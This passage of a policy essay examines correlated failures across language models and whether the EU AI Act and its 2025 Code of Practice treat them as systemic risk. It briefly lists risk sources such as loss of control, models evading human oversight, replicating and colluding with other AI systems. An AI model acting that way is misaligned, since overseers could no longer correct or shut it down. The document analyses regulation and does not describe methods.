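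*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline between these extremes. For each pair of models, it uses the other models' mistakes to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question will match. This corrects for tempting wrong answers, but it also includes any misconception shared by all the models in the baseline.

The format of a test can also create overlap. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models came from a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the errors followed the letter, not the content of the answer. The pattern depended on one small model, and without it only a smaller excess remained. A firm that asks its questions in ordinary prose might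 never encounter such errors.

When every model misses a patient's tumour, the harm to the patient is the same whether the models share a flaw or the scan is hard to read, but the remedy differs. In the test with 20 hard questions, using ten models instead of three would reduce the joint failure rate from 2.5% to 0.02%, because each extra model has an independent chance of being right. Adding models that all have the same flaw would not help.

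*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 frontier models it tested failed on the same 16 of 480 questions from a mix of tests, and on the same 6 of 200 from a harder test. Even if each model failed 40% of the questions, independent errors would make all 15 fail together on only about one question in a million. The observed rate of about 3% is also far higher than a standard formula predicts from the average correlation between pairs of models. Financial analysts have used the same formula to estimate how many loans in a bundle will default together, and it similarly underestimates joint defaults.

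Correlations between pairs of models can mislead because they do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail 10 of 100 questions, and every pair has two failures in common. If those two questions are the same for every pair, all three models fail both. If the third model always answers a pair's shared failures correctly, all three never fail the same question. The correlations between pairs are identical in both cases.

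The 22 questions that all 15 models got wrong may reflect a shared weakness, but some may be too difficult for current models or have a wrong answer in the official key. With so few questions, the true rate on the harder test could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

### Forecasting errors and human forecasters

Shared errors could do more damage if people adopted them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, for the probability of each of 568 events taken from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, and describes the three models as a single oracle with some noise.

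The figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not) from the forecast. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are not. Suppose two people independently assign random probabilities between 0 and 100% to events that happen half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. To find out how alike the models are, researchers would need to compare them with human forecasters on the same questions, using the same measure.

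Spiro has better evidence that the models err in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

To see whether the models had influenced people, he looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After he allowed for the movement towards the truth, the remaining shift towards the models' predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so the result doesn't rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters are much more accurate than the three models and have little reason to copy them. A manufacturer with no credit analyst of its own might rely on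 a model much more.

### Similar code, different strategies

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studies finished work, which people may have changed after consulting an AI model. It analyses 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

Many of these programs use a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of the programs with a seed used this number. By May 2026, almost 92% did.

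Burtch then measured how similar the programs were in their text and in what the code was meant to do. After ChatGPT's release, the text became more similar, especially variable names and the routine steps for loading data and drawing charts. He found no comparable change in how contestants approached the problems, and their use of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

His explanation is that people's work becomes more alike in the choices they leave to the AI model. For example, a contestant may specify an algorithm but leave the seed to the model. Contestants also have a strong incentive to differ from their competitors, which many firms doing routine work lack. Approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written code, but this association was only about half as strong as the one for text.

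The study doesn't measure shared errors, because similar programs can all be correct, but it does suggest where to look for them. Manufacturers are more likely to make the same mistake if they let an AI tool judge a supplier's solvency than if they use it only to collect the supplier's accounts, since they may reach different conclusions when they judge solvency themselves.

### A simulated freight market

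Identical choices can cause trouble even when each choice is reasonable. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market in which 50 AI agents each chose one of 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies differed in price, reliability and capacity.

In one version of the market, OpenAI's agents sent between 34 and 38 of their 50 first-day requests to the same carrier. Anthropic's and Google's agents also chose it more often than any other. A single shipper may have good reasons to prefer that carrier, so the choice is not an error in the usual sense. But an average load weighed 16 tons, so 34 requests came to 544 tons, and even the largest carrier could handle only about 70 tons a day.

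The market's rules then spread out the demand. An agent named three carriers in order of preference, and if the first was full, the platform tried the second and then the third. Carriers also changed their prices daily according to demand. A carrier with requests for eight times its capacity would raise its price by 70% the next day, up to a ceiling. Agents responded by trying cheaper carriers, including new ones without customer ratings.

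The market's remaining concentration varied widely between simulations. When Ezaki and colleagues showed agents how much capacity each carrier had left, concentration fell by a third and the shippers' gains doubled. Mixing models from the three providers had no clearly detectable effect, presumably because the models already had similar preferences.

In this simulation, capacity limits and prices mattered more than the variety of models. But the carriers' prices had days to adjust, and a bad first day did little harm. In the shared-failure case, the supplier goes out of business within a week, before any such adjustment can help it. A real market may also react differently from 50 simulated shippers.

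### Simultaneous failure in use

Outages are the clearest form of simultaneous failure, because every customer of a service can lose access at once. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents in cloud services that run language models as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. It notes that such incidents can disrupt thousands of customer requests. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services.

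These incidents show that many firms can depend on one service, but the dependence may have little to do with which model they use. An outage at one data centre can stop unrelated models hosted there, while copies of the same models elsewhere may keep running. An outage is also easier to notice than a wrong answer, and firms can switch to another service if they have one ready. The manufacturers in the shared-failure case receive a plausible answer, so they have no reason to look for an alternative.

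Burtch cites disruptions at Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike as examples of single points of failure, but neither involved many firms acting on an AI model's wrong judgement. Many AI agents did act together in the attack on Hugging Face, but they did so within one company's test.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. They list it among six ways that groups of agents within one organisation can fail. Their report provides methods for analysing these failures but leaves each organisation to assess how severe they are. The report gives a reason to test for monoculture collapse but doesn't show how often it occurs.

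Shared errors lead to simultaneous failure only under certain conditions. For example, many firms might ask their models the same question in the same week, as the manufacturers do, or a provider might release a faulty update that changes its model's answers for every customer on the same day. The leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues and by Jo and colleagues can reveal shared errors but contain no information about either condition.

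A firm that acts on a wrong answer may not discover the mistake, and if it does, it may not know that other firms made the same one. Audits of individual firms can also miss that the mistake is shared. Kim and colleagues point out that New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but that researchers have hardly studied what happens when several firms use the same one.

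## What the text of the AI Act supports

Even if models from different providers often make the same mistakes, the AI Act requires providers to address this only if its definition of systemic risk covers it. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Separate rules determine which models are subject to the extra duties, and those rules give more weight to the number of users than the definition does.

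### How the term entered the Act

The European Commission's initial draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose AI models. Negotiators added rules for them in 2023, which *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, links to the rapid spread of generative AI. Algolia's *Article 52b* reproduces an undated draft of what became Article 52. The draft already used the term "systemic risks", gave providers two weeks to notify the Commission of a model, and let the Commission designate models that providers had failed to report.

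The provisions have not changed since the Act's adoption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the definitions of high-impact capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 51, on classifying models, or Article 52, on the procedure. The recitals of the Omnibus, which explain its purpose, mention no change to Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designating further models.

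### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to interpret "specific to".

On the category reading, a type of risk counts as systemic only if it is unique to the most advanced models. Older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and bioterrorism, so this reading would exclude many of the dangers the legislators had in mind.

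On the level reading, the risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. For example, if an older model could give someone a little help with a biological weapon and a frontier model could give far more, the risk would be specific to frontier models.

On the shared-capability reading, the risk only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if ordinary models can do it too. False statements and discrimination on a large scale could then be systemic risks.

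Suppose analysts could estimate the yearly harm to expect from two dangers:

| | Older model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Help with attacks on power grids | €1 million | €100 million |
| Wrong answers about firms' solvency | €400 million | €200 million |

On the category reading, neither wrong answers nor attacks are a systemic risk, because the older model already poses both dangers. On the shared-capability reading, both can be systemic risks. On the level reading, only attacks are, because the frontier model increases their expected harm a hundredfold. With either model, wrong answers do more harm than attacks, but they are not a systemic risk on the level reading because the frontier model gives fewer of them.

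Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading prevails, although they would prefer a wider definition and consider the link to the most advanced models a conceptual error. The level reading fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. Hacker and colleagues reject the shared-capability reading for three reasons. First, the Code of Practice lists narrower capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills. Second, Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if ordinary writing ability were enough. Third, they read the Commission's guidelines as assuming that generic generative abilities do not qualify.

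For this last point they cite paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are less explicit than the citation suggests. The two paragraphs explain how a provider can contest its model's classification. The provider may use benchmark results and details of the model's design and training to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Neither paragraph mentions writing text or generating images.

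They do support the conclusion indirectly. If writing text were a high-impact capability, a low benchmark score would never help the provider of a language model, because even a poor language model writes text. The procedure makes sense only if "high-impact" refers to how well a model performs. Article 3(64) also supports this reading, since "match or exceed" compares levels of performance. These articles are better evidence than the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, or the Code, which experts wrote after the Act became law.

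Oddly, the level reading can exclude a danger that shrinks as models become more capable, even if it is more harmful than one that qualifies because it grows. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this reading covers hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, because more advanced models produce fewer of them. They cite a 2024 study that found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both long since superseded. A provider might still have to treat hallucinations as systemic if a better model's false statements are more convincing and people act on them more often. Hacker and colleagues think environmental damage does qualify, because larger models use more energy and water.

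More capable models may make more similar errors but still give the same wrong answer less often. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate. But more accurate models are also wrong less often. Suppose two average models are both wrong on 15% of questions and two better ones on 8%. At the estimated agreement rates of 60% and 74%, the average pair gives the same wrong answer to 9% of questions and the better pair to about 6%.

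A stronger argument is that firms use the best models for more purposes and check them less. Hacker and colleagues similarly conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because advanced models have more uses and people trust them more, though they find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased. By the same reasoning, wrong answers about solvency could be specific to a popular frontier model. A court might object that this counts reach twice, since the definition lists reach separately as a source of market impact.

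### "A significant impact on the Union market"

The words "due to their reach" are the best support within the definition for the correlated-failure reading. They mean that a risk can have the required impact because many people and firms use the models, even without any of the listed negative effects on health, safety or rights. But the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model with modest capabilities and a million users does not meet the definition just because it is popular.

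The Act also leaves unclear what counts as an impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow interpretation, covering only economic effects, that would fit the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market. They prefer a broader interpretation that treats EU law, including fundamental rights, as part of what makes up the market, but they acknowledge that the wording does not settle the question. The choice hardly matters for the shared-failure case, because cancelled orders and bankruptcies are economic effects under either interpretation, but it matters more for a model that spreads false information about an election.

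Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, criticises the definition for using "high-impact" and "significant impact" side by side. According to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary of his 2025 article, the two phrases are unclear and repetitive, and can leave readers unsure where a risk comes from and how far it must affect the internal market. He also examines how the Code tries to sort systemic risks into categories such as cyber offence, discrimination and loss of control. He assesses these categories by their effects on the market, society or both, whether a risk can spread, and how much it depends on context.

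His main worry is that providers will exploit the ambiguity. A provider could admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or argue that it fits none of the Code's categories. In variant (i) of the shared-failure case, where all the firms use one frontier model, the model's provider could argue that cheaper models give at least as many wrong answers about solvency. On the level reading, that argument may be correct. Clearer drafting would then end the dispute, but the error would still fall outside the definition.

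### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

The propagation requirement fits a common fault well, but a severe hazard need not spread from a model to downstream firms and their customers. In the attack case, for example, no downstream provider has to be involved.

Defenders of the severe-hazard reading can reply that a dangerous capability spreads even if the damage does not. If a model can plan an attack on a power grid, products built on it may offer the same help to all their users. The definition also requires only that the risk "can be" propagated. This reply works for a model on general sale but is weaker for one that its provider uses only internally, because no downstream products are built on it.

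The spread of a flaw down one value chain also differs from correlation between models. Suppose 300 firms use 20 products built on one model. A flaw in the model can reach all 300 firms through a single chain. If the products instead run on three models whose providers used the same faulty training data, the flaw is present in three chains without having passed from one to another. The definition concerns risks specific to models' capabilities, and a faulty dataset is not a capability, which counts against treating the data supplier as the start of one longer chain.

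### Where the Act counts users

The correlated-failure reading has more support outside the definition. Recital 110 of the Act mentions disruptions of critical sectors and describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community, which resembles contagion in finance. But the recital also includes weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, so it supports both readings.

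*Recital 111*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The same sentence then says that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A model can therefore qualify through its reach alone, even though the sentence opens by attributing all systemic risk to high capabilities. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

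Article 51(1)(b) makes impact a legal alternative to capabilities by allowing the Commission to classify a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) refers only to capabilities, so the text does not specify what the impact must be equivalent to. The most natural reading is that it must be equivalent to the effect of the most advanced models. In its questions and answers, the European Commission explains that a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or because it significantly affects the internal market "for other reasons".

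Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data, the computation used to train it, the types of input and output it handles, and its performance, including its autonomy and access to tools. The other two concern its users. One is the model's impact on the internal market, which is presumed to be high if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users.

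The extra duties could therefore apply to a widely used model that lacks frontier capabilities. But Article 55 would then require its provider to assess systemic risks, which the definition limits to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. On a strict interpretation, the provider would have no such risks to assess. A court could avoid this result because the definition refers to the capabilities "of general-purpose AI models" in general, not those of the model under assessment. EU courts also tend to prefer interpretations that give a provision some practical effect.

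Even on a generous interpretation, Annex XIII measures correlated failure poorly. If 300 manufacturers use tools from 20 software firms, the model's provider may have only 20 registered business users. People can also download and copy many open-weight models without registering.

The indicators for banks include whether users could switch to a substitute, but the annex's criteria do not. A model with 12,000 business users therefore meets the presumption even if they all have a replacement ready, while a model that 3,000 business users could not work without does not meet it.

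The criteria in Annex XIII do not connect one model with another. Suppose five providers each have 4,000 business users, and their models share a flaw. The flaw affects 20,000 firms, but no single model reaches 10,000 business users, the figure in the Annex. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can specify and update the criteria. It could perhaps add a measure of how easily users can switch, but it would still have to decide about one model at a time.

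### Whether advanced capabilities are enough

Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. Article 51(1) requires this classification if a model meets "any of the following conditions", and high-impact capabilities are one of them. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, the Act would cover an advanced model even if near-perfect safeguards made it harmless.

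Article 52(2) shows that the Act separates capability from risk. It lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks, which would be pointless if capability alone determined whether a model presents them.

Under the guidelines, a provider must estimate the training computation before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the Commission. In the notification, it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, or that it is but still poses no systemic risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and end only if the Commission accepts them.

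The European Commission also rejects Hacker and colleagues' example, because it counts safeguards only as part of the provider's later work to reduce the risk, not as a reason to exclude a model from the classification. Its guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed for a model with high-impact capabilities. A provider with only three customers might argue that the risk cannot spread at scale, but the Commission could treat the restricted release as another safeguard. In practice, high-impact capabilities are therefore enough for the classification unless the provider can establish an exception.

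The rebuttal procedure lets a provider avoid the duties by showing that its model's capabilities are modest, however many firms rely on the model. According to the guidelines, the Commission may still designate such a model later under Annex XIII. Wide use can therefore bring a model back under the duties, but only if the Commission decides to act.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, uses the same term but ties its duties to user numbers. Under Article 33, they apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these companies to assess four groups of systemic risk:

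- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA does not give a general definition of systemic risk, limit it to the most advanced services or require an impact on the Union market. A platform with dated technology keeps its duties as long as enough people use it, but an AI model can lose its systemic-risk status when competitors overtake it, even if many firms still rely on it.

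The DSA shows that EU legislators knew how to write a rule based on user numbers. This suggests that they deliberately made capability the main test for AI models. But the DSA also shows that "systemic risk" in EU law can cover ordinary technology that is very widely used.

The DSA, however, measures how many users a platform has and does not directly address correlated failures. Each company assesses its own service. If two platforms, each with 40 million users, bought the same faulty recommendation system, neither would meet the threshold of 45 million users, although the fault might affect more people than a fault on one platform that just met it.

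The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a large platform or search engine contains an AI model. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the company's risk management under the DSA also fulfils its corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. According to the Omnibus recitals, the DSA's assessments, mitigation measures and audits are the starting point for assessing AI systems within such services. If a very large search engine's AI gives voters a false polling date, the search engine's operator has to treat such errors as a possible risk to elections. If a chatbot outside any designated service gives the same false date, the DSA does not apply, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk may not cover the error either.

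### A biological model outside the rules

The Act can also miss a severe hazard. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* examines a family of models that predict and design proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters. Users can reach the two larger models only through the developer's online service, which filters dangerous requests.

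The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. According to the paper, ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. This assessment is based on the model's documentation, not laboratory experiments, and other researchers cited in the paper doubt that current biological tools add much real-world danger.

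The Act can classify ESM3 as a model with systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose AI model, so that question comes before any assessment of that danger. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality", which the Act does not define. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general. The Commission's guidelines weigh against including it. ESM3 does not meet their indicative test because it works with proteins instead of human language, and their examples of excluded models include specialised models of physical systems. The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

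Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input or output, which suggests that the legislators had biological models in mind. But the Commission can apply the annex only to models that count as general-purpose. The guidelines allow exceptions to their test for general-purpose models, so the Commission could decide that a model is general enough if it can perform many different tasks within biology. The paper recommends that the Commission do this and revise the guidelines. It also proposes an amendment that would let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose.

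### The attack case and the shared-failure case

The table applies the definition to the invented cases, using the level reading of "specific to".

| Case | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Significant impact on the Union market | Spread across the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| (i) Firms use one frontier model | Doubtful | Depends on scale | Yes |
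| (ii) Firms use one older model | No | Depends on scale | Yes |
| (iii) Firms use models with a shared flaw | No, or doubtful for frontier models | Depends on scale | Only within each chain |

The attack is specific to high-impact capabilities because the group could not have carried it out without the frontier model. A blackout lasting days affects safety and public security and closes businesses. Propagation is uncertain because one group used the model once. A court would probably accept that other users could misuse the same capability, especially since Recital 110 mentions offensive cyber capabilities. If it did not, the definition would exclude one of the clearest dangers the legislators named.

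In variant (i), the provider's duties under Article 55 cover the wrong answers about solvency only if they meet the definition of systemic risk. These errors do spread through the value chain, as the definition requires. The risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and showing this would take evidence that the frontier model's popularity or credibility makes the risk much greater than with an older model. One supplier's bankruptcy may also be too small to have a significant impact on the whole Union market. The Act sets no figure for this, but the same error about hundreds of suppliers would meet the definition much more easily.

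The older model in variant (ii) has no high-impact capabilities, but its provider may still have duties. If the model was at the frontier when it was new, its training may have used more than 10²⁵ operations. In that case, the presumption in Article 51(2) applies until the Commission raises the threshold or accepts the provider's argument that the model is no longer among the most advanced. If the training used less, the Commission would have to designate the model for those duties to apply. Several hundred firms are far fewer than the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, so the Commission would need other reasons to designate it.

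Variant (iii) fits the Act least well. Article 51 classifies each model separately, and no provision allows the Commission to add up the effects of several models with the same flaw. The best argument for it relies on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess such risks "at Union level, including their sources". Faulty training data could be a source, but the duty applies only to providers whose models qualify, and only to risks that meet the definition. It does not require them to find out whether their competitors trained on the same data.

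## What the 2025 Code of Practice asks providers to do

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in its final form in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

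*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the safety work into ten commitments, and most of the commitments into more detailed measures. Every signatory must assess four severe hazards. A signatory may also conclude that correlated failure is a systemic risk, but it must reach that conclusion through its own reasoning, and several steps in the process make that conclusion less likely.

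### A voluntary document

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the European Commission in some other way that it meets them. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues describe the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance and add that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under Article 55, only following a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, though providers may rely on the Code until such a standard exists. CSET therefore goes too far in stating that regulators presume signatories comply. The main practical benefit of signing is knowing which steps the AI Office will check.

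A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing its general approach to managing systemic risks. Before releasing each model, it then carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and may not proceed with the model until the risks are acceptable.

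The provider describes all this in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the day of release. It must update the report if, for example, the way people use the model changes materially. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### An open search and a fixed list

Under Measure 2.1, a provider identifies systemic risks in two ways. One is an open search, in which the provider lists the risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, the five things listed in the Act's definition. It has to draw on a long list of examples, including major accidents, threats to critical sectors, discrimination, environmental damage, harm to "economic security" and the concentration of power. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and keeps those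 that are systemic.

The other is a fixed list of four specified systemic risks, which the provider must assess whatever the open search turns up:

- CBRN: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop or obtain.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
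- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The case of one group attacking a power grid falls under cyber offence, which is on the fixed list. Signatories assess each risk on that list without first testing it against the Act's definition, so they do not have to resolve the debatable question of whether such an attack spreads "across the value chain", as the definition requires.

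The shared-failure case is not on the fixed list, so it can count as a systemic risk only through the open search. A wrong answer about a supplier's solvency doesn't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and the model remains under its provider's control. The answer does change what several hundred managers believe, but harmful manipulation means strategically distorting beliefs, and nobody planned this mistake.

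Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the chapter and also led the International AI Safety Report, which puts none of these four dangers in its systemic category. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which bound the Code but not the report, helps explain the difference.

### Essential and contributing characteristics

Risks from the open search must pass the test in Appendix 1.2. Samwald and colleagues treat the three parts of the Act's definition as essential: specificity to high-impact capabilities, market impact and propagation.

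The Code's wording differs from the Act's in one small way. The Act's sentence can mean that the *risk* must be able to spread, while the Code refers to the *impact*. Read literally, the Code's version fits correlated failure slightly better, because a wrong answer and the losses it causes both travel down the value chain, whereas a blackout reaches hospitals through power lines rather than through products built on the model.

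Six further characteristics only contribute to the assessment. The table shows how they apply to the attack case and to variant (i) of the shared-failure case, in which all the manufacturers rely on one frontier model.

| Contributing characteristic | Attack on a power grid | Shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Increases with the model's capabilities | Yes | Doubtful |
| Increases with the model's reach | Somewhat, since more users include more potential attackers | Yes |
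| Can happen faster than anyone can respond | Yes | Yes, within a week |
| Can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Yes, through the loss of electricity | Yes, through the supplier's other customers |
| Is difficult or impossible to reverse | Partly | Yes, once the supplier has closed |
| Lets a few actors or events do disproportionate harm | Yes | Yes, because one flaw is enough |

The shared wrong answer has five of the six characteristics, at least as many as the attack. But the number of these characteristics does not determine whether a risk is systemic, and they cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic. A risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities is not systemic under the Code, however far it reaches and however many failures it sets off.

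The Code treats dependence and chain reactions only as supporting evidence of systemic risk, whereas dependence makes up a large part of the Basel Committee's scores for large banks. Reach can also help establish a risk's impact on the Union market, but that impact is only one of the three essential characteristics of systemic risk.

### Sources of risk

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour and 13 other factors, such as how the provider distributes the model. Many belong to the severe-hazard reading, including the ability to evade human oversight or to replicate. A few would also interest someone looking for correlated failure:

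- the number of business users and end users
- interactions with other AI models and systems
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems
- mis-coordination or conflict with them
- unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate

The user numbers explicitly include people who use the model through another company's product, such as a manufacturer's staff using tools bought from a software firm. The registered users in Annex XIII of the Act do not include these staff. The Code also asks providers to extrapolate current adoption rates when they look for risks, so having few users at release is no reason to dismiss a risk.

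Collusion and interaction involve models that deal with each other, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, but the manufacturers' tools can give the same wrong answer without any contact. "Mis-coordination" can cover more. A provider could reasonably apply it to the first-day rush to one haulage company in the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, even though each agent made its own choice. The European Commission still describes its regulatory thinking on AI agents as preliminary and has invited bids for technical help in evaluating the agents' safety and security.

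The list omits three of the most important causes of correlated failure: training data that several providers share, rival models that closely resemble each other, and the lack of a substitute if a model fails. The list gives only examples, so a careful provider could add these causes. But a source on the list helps the provider decide whether a risk is systemic. It does not create a duty by itself, and the three essential characteristics still apply.

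### The shared-failure case, step by step

The process may never apply to variant (ii), which uses an older, cheaper model, because the chapter covers only models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk.

In variant (i), the provider of the frontier model has to conduct the open search. A conscientious provider might start from the example of economic security and note that many firms could act on the same false information about a company. Data from an earlier model might show that customers often ask about solvency. The provider then finds that two sources of the risk apply, unreliable answers and a large number of users.

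The case then probably lacks the first essential characteristic. The level reading of "specific to" lets the provider conclude that the risk is not systemic if its new model gives fewer wrong answers about solvency than the old one. The Model Report must describe how the provider identified risks, so the AI Office could notice this reasoning and challenge it.

If the provider instead keeps the risk on its list because people trust the new model more and check its answers less, the remaining steps work fairly well. The provider develops scenarios, tests the model under conditions that match its expected use, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

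For this last decision, the Code normally requires tiers that providers define by what the model can do, such as a level of hacking skill. These tiers suit the attack case but not a wrong answer, which does not become dangerous at any particular level of skill. Measure 4.1 permits other criteria for risks outside the fixed list if tiers are unsuitable. A provider could therefore decide, for example, that one error must never be able to affect more than a tenth of the buyers in an industry. The Code neither suggests nor prohibits such a limit.

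The provider could also reduce the risk under Measure 5.1, for example by filtering the model's answers or retraining it to refuse certain requests. It could train the model to summarise a supplier's accounts without saying whether the supplier is solvent, which would protect every manufacturer at once.

A provider would have limited information about how its model is used and what happens as a result. The Code requires it to document how other companies have built the model into their products, but only as far as it knows. For example, a provider may see many questions about the same supplier arrive in one week, but it will rarely know which of them lead to a cancelled order.

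Variant (iii) fails even if every provider is this careful. Suppose three providers each have 100 of the manufacturers as indirect customers, and the supplier can survive 150 cancellations. Each provider correctly finds that the worst its own model could do, 100 cancellations, would not put the supplier out of business. All three models then give the same wrong answer, the manufacturers cancel 300 orders, and the supplier closes. Each provider has assessed the risks "stemming from the model", as the Code asks, but no one was responsible for adding the three assessments together.

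The providers might still have to report the failure afterwards. Signatories must report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm. They have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days if it was involved in serious harm to property. Whether a bankruptcy counts as harm to property is unclear. If it does, the AI Office could find the common flaw from three similar reports, provided each provider learned that its model had played a part.

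### What providers must find out about rival models

No measure in the chapter asks a provider to check whether its model makes the same errors as other companies' models. The word "correlation" appears once, in a note about avoiding spurious correlations when evaluating a model. Several measures do require or encourage providers to look at what others are doing:

- Measure 3.1 suggests market analyses, for example of what other models on the market can do.
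- Measure 2.1 has providers take account of relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses.
- Measures 1.3 and 7.6 can oblige a provider to review its Framework or update its Model Report after an incident with a similar model.
- Measure 7.5 requires the provider to tell the AI Office if its work materially changes the "systemic risk landscape".
- Measure 1.1 lets providers use joint forecasts when they estimate how soon their models will reach a more dangerous tier.

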